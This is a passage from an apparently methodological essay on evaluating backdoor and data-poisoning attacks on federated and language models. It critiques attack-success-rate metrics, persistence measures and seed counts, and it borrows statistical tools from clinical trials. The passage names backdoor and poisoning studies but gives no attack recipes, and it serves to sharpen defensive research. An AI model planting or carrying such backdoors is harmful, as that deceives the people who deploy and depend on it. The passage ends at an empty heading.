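The continuous attack had a much higher peak than the sparse one with both methods, and it also reduced clean accuracy more. Kaur and colleagues considered a drop of up to 5% hard to notice, because accuracy already varied by 2 to 3% without an attack. By that standard, only the continuous attack was noticeable under plain averaging.

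The evidence on duration is weaker. Kaur and colleagues conclude that peak effectiveness is a poor guide to the long-term threat. Their main example, from one of five settings, is a sparse attack that took 250 rounds to settle below 25%, compared with 53 for a continuous one. Across the five settings, the sparse attack lasted an average of 120 rounds under plain averaging and the continuous attack 82. Without the setting that produced the 250, those averages are 88 and 89. Under FedProx, the continuous attack lasted longer on average, at 136 rounds compared with 119.

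Even in that setting, the contrast depends on the threshold. At 50%, both attacks have the shortest duration the method can record. At 20%, neither had settled below the threshold when the experiment ended, more than 900 rounds later.

The total number of rounds above each threshold shows the same dependence. These are averages over the five settings under plain averaging.

| ASR threshold | Sparse attack | Continuous attack |
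|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 rounds | 7.6 rounds |
| 40% | 14.8 rounds | 16.6 rounds |
| 30% | 136.6 rounds | 120.6 rounds |
| 25% | 336.4 rounds | 301.0 rounds |

The continuous attack outlasts the sparse attack at the two higher thresholds, but the sparse attack lasts longer at the two lower ones. If a backdoor must work at least half the time to count, both were practically gone within ten rounds.

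#### What the 336 rounds measure

Kaur and colleagues write in their abstract that the sparse backdoor stays above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack. This figure is the total $N$, which adds up scattered rounds, although the wording suggests an unbroken period. The continuous attack averages 301 rounds, so the sparse attack's figure is about 12% higher.

The two measures of duration are also inconsistent. If ASR never returned to 25% after round 250, it could not have spent more than 250 rounds above that level, but the total for the same setting is 382. The total exceeds the supposed settling time in all 20 combinations that Kaur and colleagues tested. Their shortest possible settling time is 20 rounds, which they describe as the first "measurement window", so they may have required ASR to stay below the threshold only for a limited time. In that case, round 250 is the end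 of the first long period below the threshold, and the backdoor worked again afterwards.

It is also uncertain how much of this time reflects the backdoor. The sparse attack's ASR was above 25% in about 37% of the follow-up rounds and above 30% in about 15%. If ASR were normally distributed around a constant 23%, with the 6.1-point standard deviation measured after the attack, it would be above 25% about 37% of the time and above 30% about 13% of the time. The long duration therefore looks more like a steady level of around 23% than a slow decline.

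Kaur and colleagues interpret such a level as a backdoor that stabilises without disappearing. But an unattacked model would also miss some crimes filmed in the dark. If it missed 23% of them, the backdoor would be gone and ordinary errors would explain the remaining rounds above 25%. Subtracting the results of a parallel run without attackers would show which explanation is right.

### When the attack and the observation stop

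A defence can slow an attack without lowering its final success rate. In one experiment in *Federated Art Chase*, a study from October 2026, all ten clients were malicious and labelled their pictures of circles as donuts. With plain averaging, the attack's success rate passed 50% in round 6 and 80% in round 7. With the FLTrust defence, it passed both levels in round 9. After 50 rounds, it was 97.80% in both cases.

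Final-round ASR shows no benefit from the defence. But if training had stopped after round 8, ASR would have been above 80% without FLTrust and below 50% with it, a difference of more than 30 points. A researcher can report the delay separately as the first round in which ASR passes a threshold. A delay of two rounds could help if the operator checked the clients every few rounds, but it would matter little in a system that trains for months.

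Stopping early can also change how effective a defence appears when it does reduce ASR. In the same study's backdoor test with half the clients malicious, ASR was still rising when training ended. In round 40, ASR was 27.3% without FLTrust and 3.0% with it, a reduction by a factor of 9.1. Ten rounds later the factor had fallen to 7.8, but the gap had grown from 24.3 to 27.3 percentage points. Researchers could truthfully describe the defence as becoming less effective, based on the factor, or more effective, based on the gap.

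The length of the attack window matters just as much. Qin and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10 with a 50-round window and found success rates far below those Zhang and colleagues had published. Under plain averaging, ASR was 0.76% with one malicious client among 100 and 63.50% with ten. With ten, ASR fell to 3.35% when the server limited the size of updates and to 1.67% when the server also added noise.

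To check whether they had reproduced the attack incorrectly, Qin and colleagues extended the window to 100 rounds and kept ten malicious clients. ASR rose considerably under several defences, and the results with limited or noisy updates became consistent with the original paper. They concluded that the short window was the main cause of the discrepancy and that researchers should always state its length. All their experiments use the same random seed, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Their explanation is still plausible, because the server draws a single client only about five times in 50 rounds, while the attackers in the original experiments took part in at least 40 rounds.

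A short follow-up can miss a late collapse. Qin and colleagues started their attack, DOPA, with one malicious client and followed it for 2,000 rounds. Under RFA and FoolsGold, ASR stayed close to 100% throughout. Under trimmed mean, the backdoor remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds. A version of DOPA without one of its components also worked for a long time under trimmed mean, but its ASR dropped rapidly after about 1,000 rounds and eventually approached zero. The 300-round follow-up that Dao and colleagues use would have shown all of these attacks lasting at least 299 rounds, but not which ones would later fail.

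DOPA's long lifespans need the same caution as IBA's. DOPA's trigger worked on a separately trained clean model 50.38% of the time, so at a 50% threshold the backdoor might appear to survive even after training by honest clients had erased it. The results under RFA and FoolsGold are more convincing because an ASR near 100% is well above the clean model's rate.

Researchers can compare experiments with different follow-up periods by truncating them all to the shortest period. If one experiment tracks a backdoor for 300 rounds and another for 2,000, researchers can fairly compare how many of the first 300 rounds had an ASR above 50%, provided that the attack windows and thresholds match. They need the ASR for every round, because they can't determine from a published lifespan of 1,200 rounds how many of the first 300 were above the threshold.

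## Fluctuation within a run and between runs

Two experiments with the same attack window, threshold and follow-up can still give different results, because ASR may swing from one round to the next and a repeat with a new random seed may end at a different level. Chen and colleagues argue that instability makes final-round ASR overstate how effective attacks are, but they use "instability" for several different things.

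The ASR of some attacks fluctuates within a single run. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the ASR of an attack called BAEVFL fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs (passes through the training data) and returned to 100% two epochs later.

Other attacks have ASRs that vary between runs that differ only in the seed. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports ASRs from 63.6% to 99.8% over five runs of WaNet, an attack on image classifiers. The ASRs of three other attacks varied by less than 0.5 percentage points, also over five seeds.

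Sensitivity to settings differs from fluctuation within or between runs because it can be perfectly repeatable. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tested backdoors in systems that detect malicious network traffic. With a defence called RepGuard, ASR averaged 10% over six seeds when the trigger was faint and nearly 100% when it was four times as strong.

Chen and colleagues also count sensitivity to the share of malicious clients as instability. ASR doesn't rise steadily as malicious clients are added, which they take as a sign of brittleness, but noise alone could cause this. If an attack worked equally well at all five shares they tested, and each point came from one run, there would be a 1 in 120 chance that the five results rose in order.

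### When the last round overstates an attack

Suppose that ASR fluctuates around a steady level $\mu$, so that

$$A_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t] = 0$$

The expected value of the last round, $\mathbb{E}[A_T]$, is then also $\mu$. The last round is as noisy as any other, but not biased upward. Zhao and colleagues warn that an attack may look successful because training happens to end at a favourable point; by the same reasoning, an unfavourable end point may make it look like a failure.

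When ASR is skewed across rounds, the last round can overstate the mean most of the time without overstating it on average. If an attack has an ASR of 95% in nine rounds out of ten and 5% in the other, its mean is 86%. The last round's ASR will be 9 points above the mean nine times out of ten and 81 points below it the tenth time, so the errors cancel on average. With the proportions reversed, the last round would usually understate the mean.

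A trend biases the last round relative to the tail mean. If ASR rises by $b$ points per round, the last round's ASR exceeds the average of the last $m$ rounds by $b(m-1)/2$. A rise of 0.1 points per round over 200 rounds gives a gap of about 10 points. When ASR falls, as it often does after the attackers leave, the last round is lower than the tail mean. The last round still correctly describes the last model, so if that model is the one in use, the tail mean is misleading.

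BSV does not distinguish trends from fluctuations. If ASR climbs steadily from 60% to 100% over the tail, BSV is about 11.5 points, even though ASR never falls.

### The highest of many rounds

Unlike final-round ASR, peak ASR is biased upward by construction. If ASR in each round varies independently and normally around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum of $n$ rounds is $\mu + c_n\sigma$, where $c_n$ grows with $n$. The table uses a standard deviation of 6 points, close to what Kaur and colleagues measured after their attacks ended.

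| Rounds | $c_n$ | Expected peak above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 19 points |

An attack with a steady ASR of 60% would therefore have an expected peak of about 75% in 100 rounds. The expected peak would be higher in a longer experiment with the same attack. Real rounds are not independent, which makes the bias smaller, and ASR cannot exceed 100%.

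Dao and colleagues recommend peak ASR for comparing defences, as an upper bound on what an attack achieved. Comparing peaks penalises defences under which ASR is noisy. Under plain averaging, they found a 12.3-point gap between peak and tail mean, which could come entirely from independent noise with a standard deviation of about 4 points over 300 rounds. Ordinary noise can't explain the gap under FoolsGold, where an edge-case attack peaked at 92.3% but averaged 14.5% over the last 30 attack rounds, so ASR in that run must have trended or jumped.

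Doctors face the same bias when they record a patient's best result. *Assessing efgartigimod dosing patterns and Myasthenia Gravis Activities of Daily Living outcomes* (Narayanaswami, Smith and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,326 people with myasthenia gravis, a disease whose muscle weakness varies from day to day. On a 24-point symptom scale, patients had improved by an average of 4.5 points at month 18, but by 5.9 points when measured by their best scores.

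Patients had about ten assessments on average, with a range of 4 to 104. If ten scores fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the best will be about 1.4 points better than the mean, enough to account for the whole gap. Narayanaswami and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug's maker, acknowledge that the best score depends on how often patients are assessed and does not measure durability.

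The bias also appears when researchers pick the best of several seeds, settings or attacks. Suppose six attacks are equally good and each final-round ASR has a standard error of 6 points. On average, the apparent winner's measured ASR will be about 7.6 points above its true level. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the excess falls to about 3.2 points.

This is probably the best argument for Chen and colleagues' claim. If researchers mainly publish attacks that beat earlier ones, published final-round ASRs will tend to be too high, and tail means will tend to be too high by less. But the cause is selective publication, and they do not measure how much of it occurs.

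### Why 50 rounds count as about six

Averaging ASR over rounds reduces noise less than averaging the same number of independent measurements would. The server builds each model by adding an update to the previous one, so if ASR is unusually high in one round, it is likely to be high in the next.

A first-order autoregressive series is a simple way to describe this. Each deviation from the mean is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous deviation plus fresh noise, and $\phi$ is the correlation between neighbouring rounds. For a long series, $m$ rounds carry as much information about the mean as

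$$m_{\text{eff}} = m\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}$$

independent rounds. With $\phi = 0.8$, 50 rounds are worth 50 × 0.2/1.8, or about 5.6. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the standard error of the mean is $6/\sqrt{5.6}$, about 2.5 points. Treating the rounds as independent would give $6/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.85.

| Rounds averaged | Equivalent independent rounds | Standard error | If wrongly treated as independent |
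|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 30 | 3.3 | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 5.6 | 2.5 points | 0.85 points |
| 200 | 22 | 1.3 points | 0.42 points |

Dao and colleagues use the 30-round average, and Chen and colleagues average over 50 or 200 rounds. The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. Researchers can estimate the actual correlation from a run's ASR curve, and it is likely to be higher when the server applies only a small fraction of each update.

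### The run as the unit to repeat

Measuring attack success rate in many rounds of a single run is like taking 50 blood samples from one patient. It tells investigators a lot about that run but almost nothing about how runs differ.

Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the true level between runs and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation within a run. With $R$ runs, the standard error of the overall mean is

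$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R\,m_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Adding rounds shrinks only the second term, while adding runs shrinks both. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 10 points and rounds fluctuate as before.

| Experiment | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One run, last round | 11.7 points |
| One run, mean of last 50 rounds | 10.3 points |
| One run, mean of last 200 rounds | 10.1 points |
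| Five runs, last round of each | 5.2 points |
| Five runs, mean of last 50 rounds of each | 4.6 points |

In this example, the final-round ASR averaged over five runs is about twice as precise as a 200-round tail mean from one run. A researcher with a limited budget should usually prioritize adding seeds over choosing which rounds to average. Extra seeds help less for attacks that hardly vary between seeds, like the three in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, but researchers can't identify such attacks without running several seeds.

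Testing more inputs doesn't show how much ASR varies between training runs. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of models that generate text and images, reports no repeated training runs, partly because each main result covers 1,000 outputs. At an ASR of 50%, 1,000 independent outputs give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That margin applies to one trained model, and retraining could change ASR by far more.

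Sharing a seed between the attacked run and the control is useful but does not replace repetition. In *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA sequences, the clean and poisoned runs of one model differ only where poisoned samples replace clean ones. Comparing these runs is like giving a drug to one of two identical twins. The difference between the twins is a good measure of the drug's effect on that pair, but other pairs might respond differently.

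### How many seeds poisoning studies use

Papers differ in whether they repeat runs, and limited computing power is a common reason for not doing so. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) omits error bars because its experiments ran on a single graphics processor. *ShadowFPT* (2026), which presents a federated backdoor attack, reports no error bars or significance tests over repeated seeds and lists this as a limitation. Kaur and colleagues ran every configuration five times. These examples do not show how common single runs are in the field.

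Guidance on repeating runs is uneven. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) examined 50 defences for federated learning and lists six pitfalls in how researchers test them, such as overly simple datasets and weak attacks, but using too few seeds is not one of them. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of backdoor defence evaluation, recommends repeated runs and reporting measures of spread such as the standard deviation and interquartile range.

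Even three seeds leave a lot of uncertainty. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals over three seeds for some of its tests. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±25 points with three runs, ±12 with five and ±7 with ten.

Tusar and Sazid's results changed when they added seeds. In a test with very uneven client data, RepGuard's ASR was 36% in a pilot with three seeds and 48% with six. If the six include the original three, the three new seeds averaged 60%. On another dataset, the pilot suggested a significant gap between defences, but it disappeared with six seeds.

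Six runs may still be too few. The 48% average had a standard deviation of 31 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 81%. The rival defence FLTrust had an ASR of 86%. The difference between the two defences had a p-value of 0.008 in a test that assumes normally distributed differences and 0.06 in one that uses only the ranks of those differences.

A single run per setting can also make it look as if there is a threshold. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied small add-ons that adapt a language model to a task. With one seed, ASR jumped from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. The threshold could have been real, or ASR could have risen gradually with large differences between seeds, so the researchers ran a finer test with several seeds.

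Testing an attack in many different settings can partly substitute for repeating each run. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), on poisoned training data for language models, calls repeating each condition five times prohibitively expensive. Instead, it pools 32 attacked runs across models and targets and compares them with 32 clean runs. The mean ASR was 51% in the attacked runs and 0.25% in the clean ones, which is convincing evidence that the attack works.

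The pooled runs are less useful for comparing defences. The mean ASR was 55.7% without a defence and 47.7% with the most effective one, over 16 runs each. Treating these as independent groups gives a difference of 8 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Comparing runs that share a model and target might narrow the margin.

### Time in range

Doctors often care about how long a measurement stays within a safe range. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is a standard example. Too little leaves patients at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause serious bleeding. Doctors monitor it with the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how slowly blood clots, and aim for a value between 2 and 3 for most patients.

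The time in therapeutic range is the share of days on which INR is within those limits. Since patients may go weeks between tests, the usual method assumes that INR changes in a straight line from one test to the next. If it rises from 2.4 to 3.6 over 28 days, it passes 3.0 on day 14, so the patient spends half the time in range.

How well a treatment compares with another can depend on this measure. In 2008, Connolly and colleagues analysed a trial that compared anticoagulants such as warfarin with a combination of clopidogrel and aspirin in people with an irregular heartbeat. In clinics whose patients had their INR in range more than 65% of the time, strokes and other vascular events were about twice as common on the combination as on anticoagulants. The other clinics showed no clear difference between the treatments. Clinics with good INR control may also have provided better care in other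 ways, so INR control may not fully explain why the results differed.

The traditional measure in diabetes is HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months. An average can hide dangerous swings. Someone who spends half the time at 50 mg/dL and half at 250 has the same mean as someone who stays at 150, but the first person is never within the usual target range of 70 to 180. Continuous glucose monitors can measure time in range directly, and guidelines recommend at least 70% for most adults.

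### Whether variability adds to the mean

Time in range depends on both the average and the spread, so a link between time in range and health does not show that variability itself is harmful. In a 2019 analysis of a diabetes trial, Beck and colleagues found that each 10-point reduction in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease. Lachin and colleagues had analyzed the same trial in 2017 and found that glucose variability within the day added no apparent information about such complications once they accounted for mean glucose. Variability still matters in the short term, because wider swings around the same mean cause more episodes of dangerously low glucose.

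The evidence on blood pressure also conflicts. In 2010, Rothwell and colleagues studied people who had had a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic attack. In one trial, the 10% of patients whose systolic pressure varied most over seven visits had about six times the stroke risk of the 10% whose pressure varied least, and mean pressure did not explain the link. In 2012, Mancia and colleagues found no such link in people with mild to moderate high blood pressure, whose outcomes were related to mean pressure instead. Variability may matter more in patients at high risk, or it may partly be a sign of other problems, such as missed doses or stiff arteries.

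The mean ASR limits the standard deviation, which cannot exceed $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when the mean is $p$. An attack with a BSA of 98% can have a BSV of at most 14 percentage points, while one with a BSA of 50% can have a BSV of up to 50. Part of the instability that Chen and colleagues found under practical conditions may therefore reflect lower averages, so BSV is most informative for comparing attacks with a similar BSA.

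### The share of rounds above a threshold

For a backdoor, the equivalent of time in range is the share of observed rounds in which ASR exceeds a threshold $\kappa$. Warfarin's range needs two limits because the drug's effect can be too strong or too weak, but an attacker only needs a lower limit. Using a share rather than a count puts experiments of different lengths on the same scale.

If ASR is normally distributed around a steady mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected share of ASR values above a threshold $\kappa$ is $\Phi\left((\mu-\kappa)/\sigma\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table uses $\kappa = 50\%$.

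| Mean ASR | Share above 50%, standard deviation 5 points | Share above 50%, standard deviation 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 69% |
| 40% | 2% | 31% |

Larger swings make an attack less reliable if its mean is above the threshold, but they give an attack with a mean below the threshold more rounds in which it works. A high BSV therefore doesn't always benefit the defender, although Chen and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the attack.

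In this idealised case, the share can be calculated from the mean and standard deviation, so it adds no information. It is more useful when ASR jumps between extremes, as BAEVFL's did, and the normal curve describes it poorly.

Like any measure based on a threshold, the share discards information, including the order of the rounds. Sixty successful rounds out of 100 give the same share whether they are consecutive or alternate with failures. An average share of 60% over ten runs could mean that the backdoor works in 60% of the rounds of every run, or in every round of six runs and no round of the other four. Publishing the share for each run would distinguish these two cases.

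The measured reliability of an attack also depends on which rounds and runs are included. Narayanaswami and colleagues report that more than three quarters of the patients who improved by at least two points maintained that improvement for over 80% of their remaining follow-up. But they start counting at each patient's first such improvement and leave out the 362 patients who never had one. A poisoning study that counted this way would make an attack look more reliable than it is.

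Infrequent testing can miss swings. Narayanaswami and colleagues assume that each score holds until the next assessment, on average about two months later. If Zhao and colleagues had tested BAEVFL only every fourth epoch, they could have recorded 100% before and after its collapse and missed the 0% in between.

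## Collateral damage: adverse events in trials and lost accuracy in models

Investigators can measure a drug's benefit at the right time and in enough patients but still overlook its harms, so they record harms separately. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, distinguishes this from an adverse effect, which someone has attributed to the treatment. Investigators who record every event don't have to decide why a particular patient had a stroke, because if the drug causes strokes, the treated group should have more of them than the control group.

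The nearest equivalent to adverse events in poisoning research is utility cost, the loss of clean accuracy that an attack causes. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy over the whole test set, whereas a good trial report lists each kind of harm.

### How trials report harm

In *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) ask for the number of people affected in each group, the relative and absolute differences, and an explicit zero where nobody was affected. One of their examples comes from Hernandez and co-authors' trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide.

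| Event | Albiglutide (4,717 patients) | Placebo (4,715 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) | Extra cases per 1,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection site reaction | 86 | 29 | 2.96 (1.95 to 4.51) | 12 (7 to 16) |
| Severe low blood sugar | 31 | 55 | 0.56 (0.36 to 0.87) | -5 (-9 to -1) |
| Pancreatitis | 10 | 7 | 1.43 (0.54 to 3.75) | 1 (-1 to 2) |
| Thyroid cancer | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 (-1 to 1) |

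Judging by relative risk, albiglutide seems to have nearly halved severe low blood sugar, but the absolute benefit was only five fewer cases per 1,000 patients. The risk of pancreatitis on albiglutide could be anywhere from about half to nearly four times the risk on placebo, so even more than 9,000 patients were too few to show whether the drug raises or lowers it.

Severity needs separate reporting too. Cancer trials usually grade events from 1 (mild) to 5 (fatal), and authors often list only events of grade 3 or above, or only those that affected at least 5% of patients. Junqueira and colleagues advise against both cut-offs. A frequency cut-off can omit a rare but serious harm, and a severity cut-off omits mild harms that may make people stop taking the drug. Broad categories can also hide harms, for example when a report counts migraines with headaches or bleeding with bruises.

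A trial can also miss a harm by looking for it at the wrong time. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can trigger a dangerous clotting reaction 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial that looked for this reaction only on days 1 to 5 after surgery, too early for most cases to have developed.

Some trials begin with a run-in period, in which everyone takes the drug and those who tolerate it badly leave before randomisation. If the report omits the people who left, the drug seems easier to tolerate than it is. Similarly, a poisoning researcher who discards runs in which the model collapsed, or tunes an attack until accuracy holds and reports only the final settings, makes the attack seem less harmful to accuracy than it is.

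Medicine's rules for reporting harms are a better model than its practice. Junqueira and colleagues reviewed assessments of 522 trials against the 2004 version of their guideline and found that compliance with individual items ranged from 9% to 69%. They also cite evidence that more than half of the deaths and suicides in trials of psychiatric drugs were missing from the published reports.

### Zero events in 300 patients

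Investigators usually choose a trial's size to detect a benefit, and harms are often much rarer. They need about 385 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, but about 2,300 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise in the risk of a complication from 1% to 2%.

With a small trial, investigators may see no cases at all. If each patient has a probability $p$ of the event, the chance of seeing none in 300 patients is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% satisfies

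$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

According to the rule of three, if no adverse events occur among $n$ patients, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about $3/n$, provided that $n$ is more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) restate it to say that after no events in one group of $n$ patients, three in the next $n$ would be quite possible.

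A drug that kills one patient in 1,000 would cause no deaths in 74% of trials with 300 treated patients. If a million people then took it, about 1,000 would die. The rule also assumes that investigators noticed every event, which is doubtful if they relied on patients to mention symptoms unprompted.

### Weighing side effects against survival

Once they have measured benefit and harm, doctors still have to weigh one against the other. Cancer researchers sometimes do this with Q-TWiST, short for quality-adjusted time without symptoms of disease or toxicity. They divide survival into time with severe side effects before the cancer progresses (TOX), time before progression without them (TWiST), and time after progression (REL, for relapse). A month of TWiST usually counts in full and the other months count for less:

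$$\text{Q-TWiST} = u_{\text{TOX}}\times\text{TOX} + \text{TWiST} + u_{\text{REL}}\times\text{REL}$$

In *Quality-adjusted survival in patients with metastatic colorectal cancer treated with fruquintinib*, Stintzing, Tabernero and colleagues (2025) weighted both TOX and REL at 0.5. The 691 patients had advanced bowel cancer and took either fruquintinib or a placebo.

| Mean months | Fruquintinib | Placebo |
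|---|---|---|
| TOX | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| TWiST | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| REL | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Q-TWiST | 0.25 + 4.1 + 1.95 = 6.3 | 0.1 + 1.9 + 2.2 = 4.2 |

Before rounding, the difference is 2.0 months, or 31.4% of average survival on placebo. By convention, a gain above 10% is clinically important and one above 15% is clearly so. Fruquintinib's gain is well above both thresholds because patients spent so little time with severe side effects. Even if a month with those effects were given a value of zero, the difference would hardly change.

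The weights matter more when a drug does more harm. *Analysis of quality-adjusted survival time without symptoms or toxicity for pembrolizumab* (Zhang, Diez Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 749 people with oesophageal cancer. Adding pembrolizumab to chemotherapy increased the average time with severe side effects from 2.12 to 3.69 months, and the time without them from 4.44 to 5.83 months. With weights of 0.5, the relative gain was 16.2%, which is clearly important by the usual standard.

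The published gain ranges from 8.7% to 23.7% across other weights. The mean times reproduce the lower figure if a month with severe side effects counts for nothing and a month after progression counts in full, and the higher figure if those weights are swapped. A patient who dreads side effects could therefore reasonably put the gain below the 10% threshold. Counting side effects of every grade and using weights from patients' questionnaires reduced the gain to 10.6%.

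Q-TWiST's weights are at least explicit, so anyone who disagrees with them can substitute others, as long as the authors publish the time spent in each state.

### How a composite can hide deaths

Many trials use a composite endpoint, which counts a patient as soon as any of several events happens. This produces more events, so investigators need fewer patients, but the composite normally gives every event the same weight. Dayan, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, construct an extreme example in which 49 of 91 treated patients die and 49 of 91 control patients go to hospital. The hazard ratio of 0.68 favours the treatment because the hospital stays happen earlier than the deaths.

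*Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery* (POISE Study Group, 2008) reports a large real trial that came close to this. In the trial, 8,351 patients received either metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, or a placebo around the time of an operation. The primary endpoint was a composite of cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal cardiac arrest within 30 days.

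| Outcome within 30 days | Metoprolol (4,174 patients) | Placebo (4,177 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary composite | 244 | 290 |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 152 | 215 |
| Non-fatal cardiac arrest | 21 | 19 |
| Cardiovascular death | 75 | 58 |
| Death from any cause | 129 | 97 |
| Stroke | 41 | 19 |

The trial succeeded on its primary endpoint, with a hazard ratio of 0.84 and a p-value of 0.04. Yet for every 1,000 patients treated, there were about eight more deaths and five more strokes. Non-fatal heart attacks were the most common component of the composite endpoint, so they largely determined its result. Only about a third of the patients who had one also had symptoms such as chest pain, whereas most stroke survivors needed help with everyday activities or were incapacitated.

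Adding the missing harms to the composite would not have solved the problem. Deaths from any cause, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal strokes add up to 308 on metoprolol and 326 on placebo, although some patients may be counted twice. The total still slightly favours metoprolol, even though more patients died on it. The separate counts show the danger. The POISE Study Group reported them prominently and concluded that patients were unlikely to accept the risks.

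Ranking the events by importance helps, but it can make a small benefit look large. In the win ratio, investigators compare pairs of patients on the most serious event first and move to milder ones only if that does not separate them. Dayan and colleagues give an example of 100 pairs in which the treated patient does better in three, the control patient does better in two, and the other 95 are tied. The win ratio is 3/2, or 1.5, although the treatment helped only one more patient in 100. The same could happen if researchers ranked attacks by how often one beat another across runs and ignored the ties.

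Chen and colleagues avoid a composite by asking for effectiveness, stability and utility cost as three separate results. But clean accuracy is itself a kind of composite, because it combines all types of error with equal weight.

### Accuracy by class and by client

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the images in each of ten equally sized classes. If an attack reduces accuracy on one class to 30%, overall accuracy falls by 6 points to 84%. With 100 equally sized classes, the same drop in one class would reduce overall accuracy by 0.6 points. On the hospital records of Texas100, a model could completely stop recognising one kind of patient and lose about one point of accuracy, if the 100 classes are equally common.

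Some attacks are designed to cause this kind of damage. When all ten clients in *Federated Art Chase* relabelled circles as donuts, the model classified 97.8% of ordinary circle pictures as donuts. If the test set has ten classes of 500 pictures, as its counts suggest, this error alone could reduce overall accuracy by at most 9.8 points. Because this attack uses no trigger, some of the same errors count both as attack success and as lost accuracy.

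A group of clients can suffer in the same way. Chen and colleagues pool test data from all 100 clients, so if accuracy fell from 90% to 20% for three clients with average amounts of data, the pooled figure would fall by only 2.1 points. If those three clients were hospitals, the model could be useless to them.

Reporting accuracy for each class and each client would reveal these losses, but estimates from smaller samples are noisier. Texas100 has 67,330 records, so a 10% test set leaves about 67 per class. An accuracy of 90% in one class would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Even if the attack caused no new errors among the 67, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 4%, by the rule of three. Among 100 classes, around five would show a "significant" change by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can guard against these chance findings by naming the most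 important classes in advance, or by checking whether the same class collapses in several runs.

### What "no significant accuracy loss" leaves open

Researchers who propose attacks want to show that they preserve clean accuracy, so they often report that the loss was small or not statistically significant. But a test on too few images can miss a real loss.

Medical investigators face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or more convenient drug works about as well as the standard one. In a non-inferiority trial, they choose in advance the largest loss of benefit they would accept, called the margin. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the loss and accept the new drug only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

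The same method works for accuracy. Suppose a clean model scores 90% and an attacked model 89%, each on 10,000 images. Treating these as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.89\times 0.11}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.43 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval is 1 ± 0.85 points. The table compares this with a test on 1,000 images, using a margin of 2 points.

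| Images per model | 95% interval for the loss | Significant loss? | Loss shown to be below 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | -1.7 to 3.7 points | No | No |
| 10,000 | 0.15 to 1.85 points | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 test images, a researcher could truthfully write "no significant accuracy loss" but could not rule out a loss of 3.7 points. With 10,000, the loss is significant, but there is good evidence that it is less than 2 points. The larger test is therefore stronger support for the attack's stealth, even though its result sounds worse. Neither test would be enough to show stealth if the margin were 1 point.

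#### Testing both models on the same images

Researchers usually test both models on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Most images are easy or hard for both models, and these say nothing about the difference. Only the disagreements count. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the clean model classifies correctly and $c$ the number that only the attacked model does. With $n$ images, the loss is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

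$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

A one-point loss on 10,000 images means that $b$ exceeds $c$ by 100, but the interval depends on how many disagreements there are.

| Only the clean model correct | Only the attacked model correct | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 890 | 0.15 to 1.85 points |
| 300 | 200 | 0.56 to 1.44 points |
| 100 | 0 | 0.80 to 1.20 points |

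The top row is what unrelated errors would produce, so it matches the calculation for independent samples. In the middle row, the researcher could conclude that the loss is below 1.5 points, which they could not conclude from the unpaired analysis. The number of disagreements is also worth reporting because an attack that breaks 300 predictions and repairs 200 has changed the model more than one that only breaks 100, even though the net loss is the same.

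#### Variation between runs

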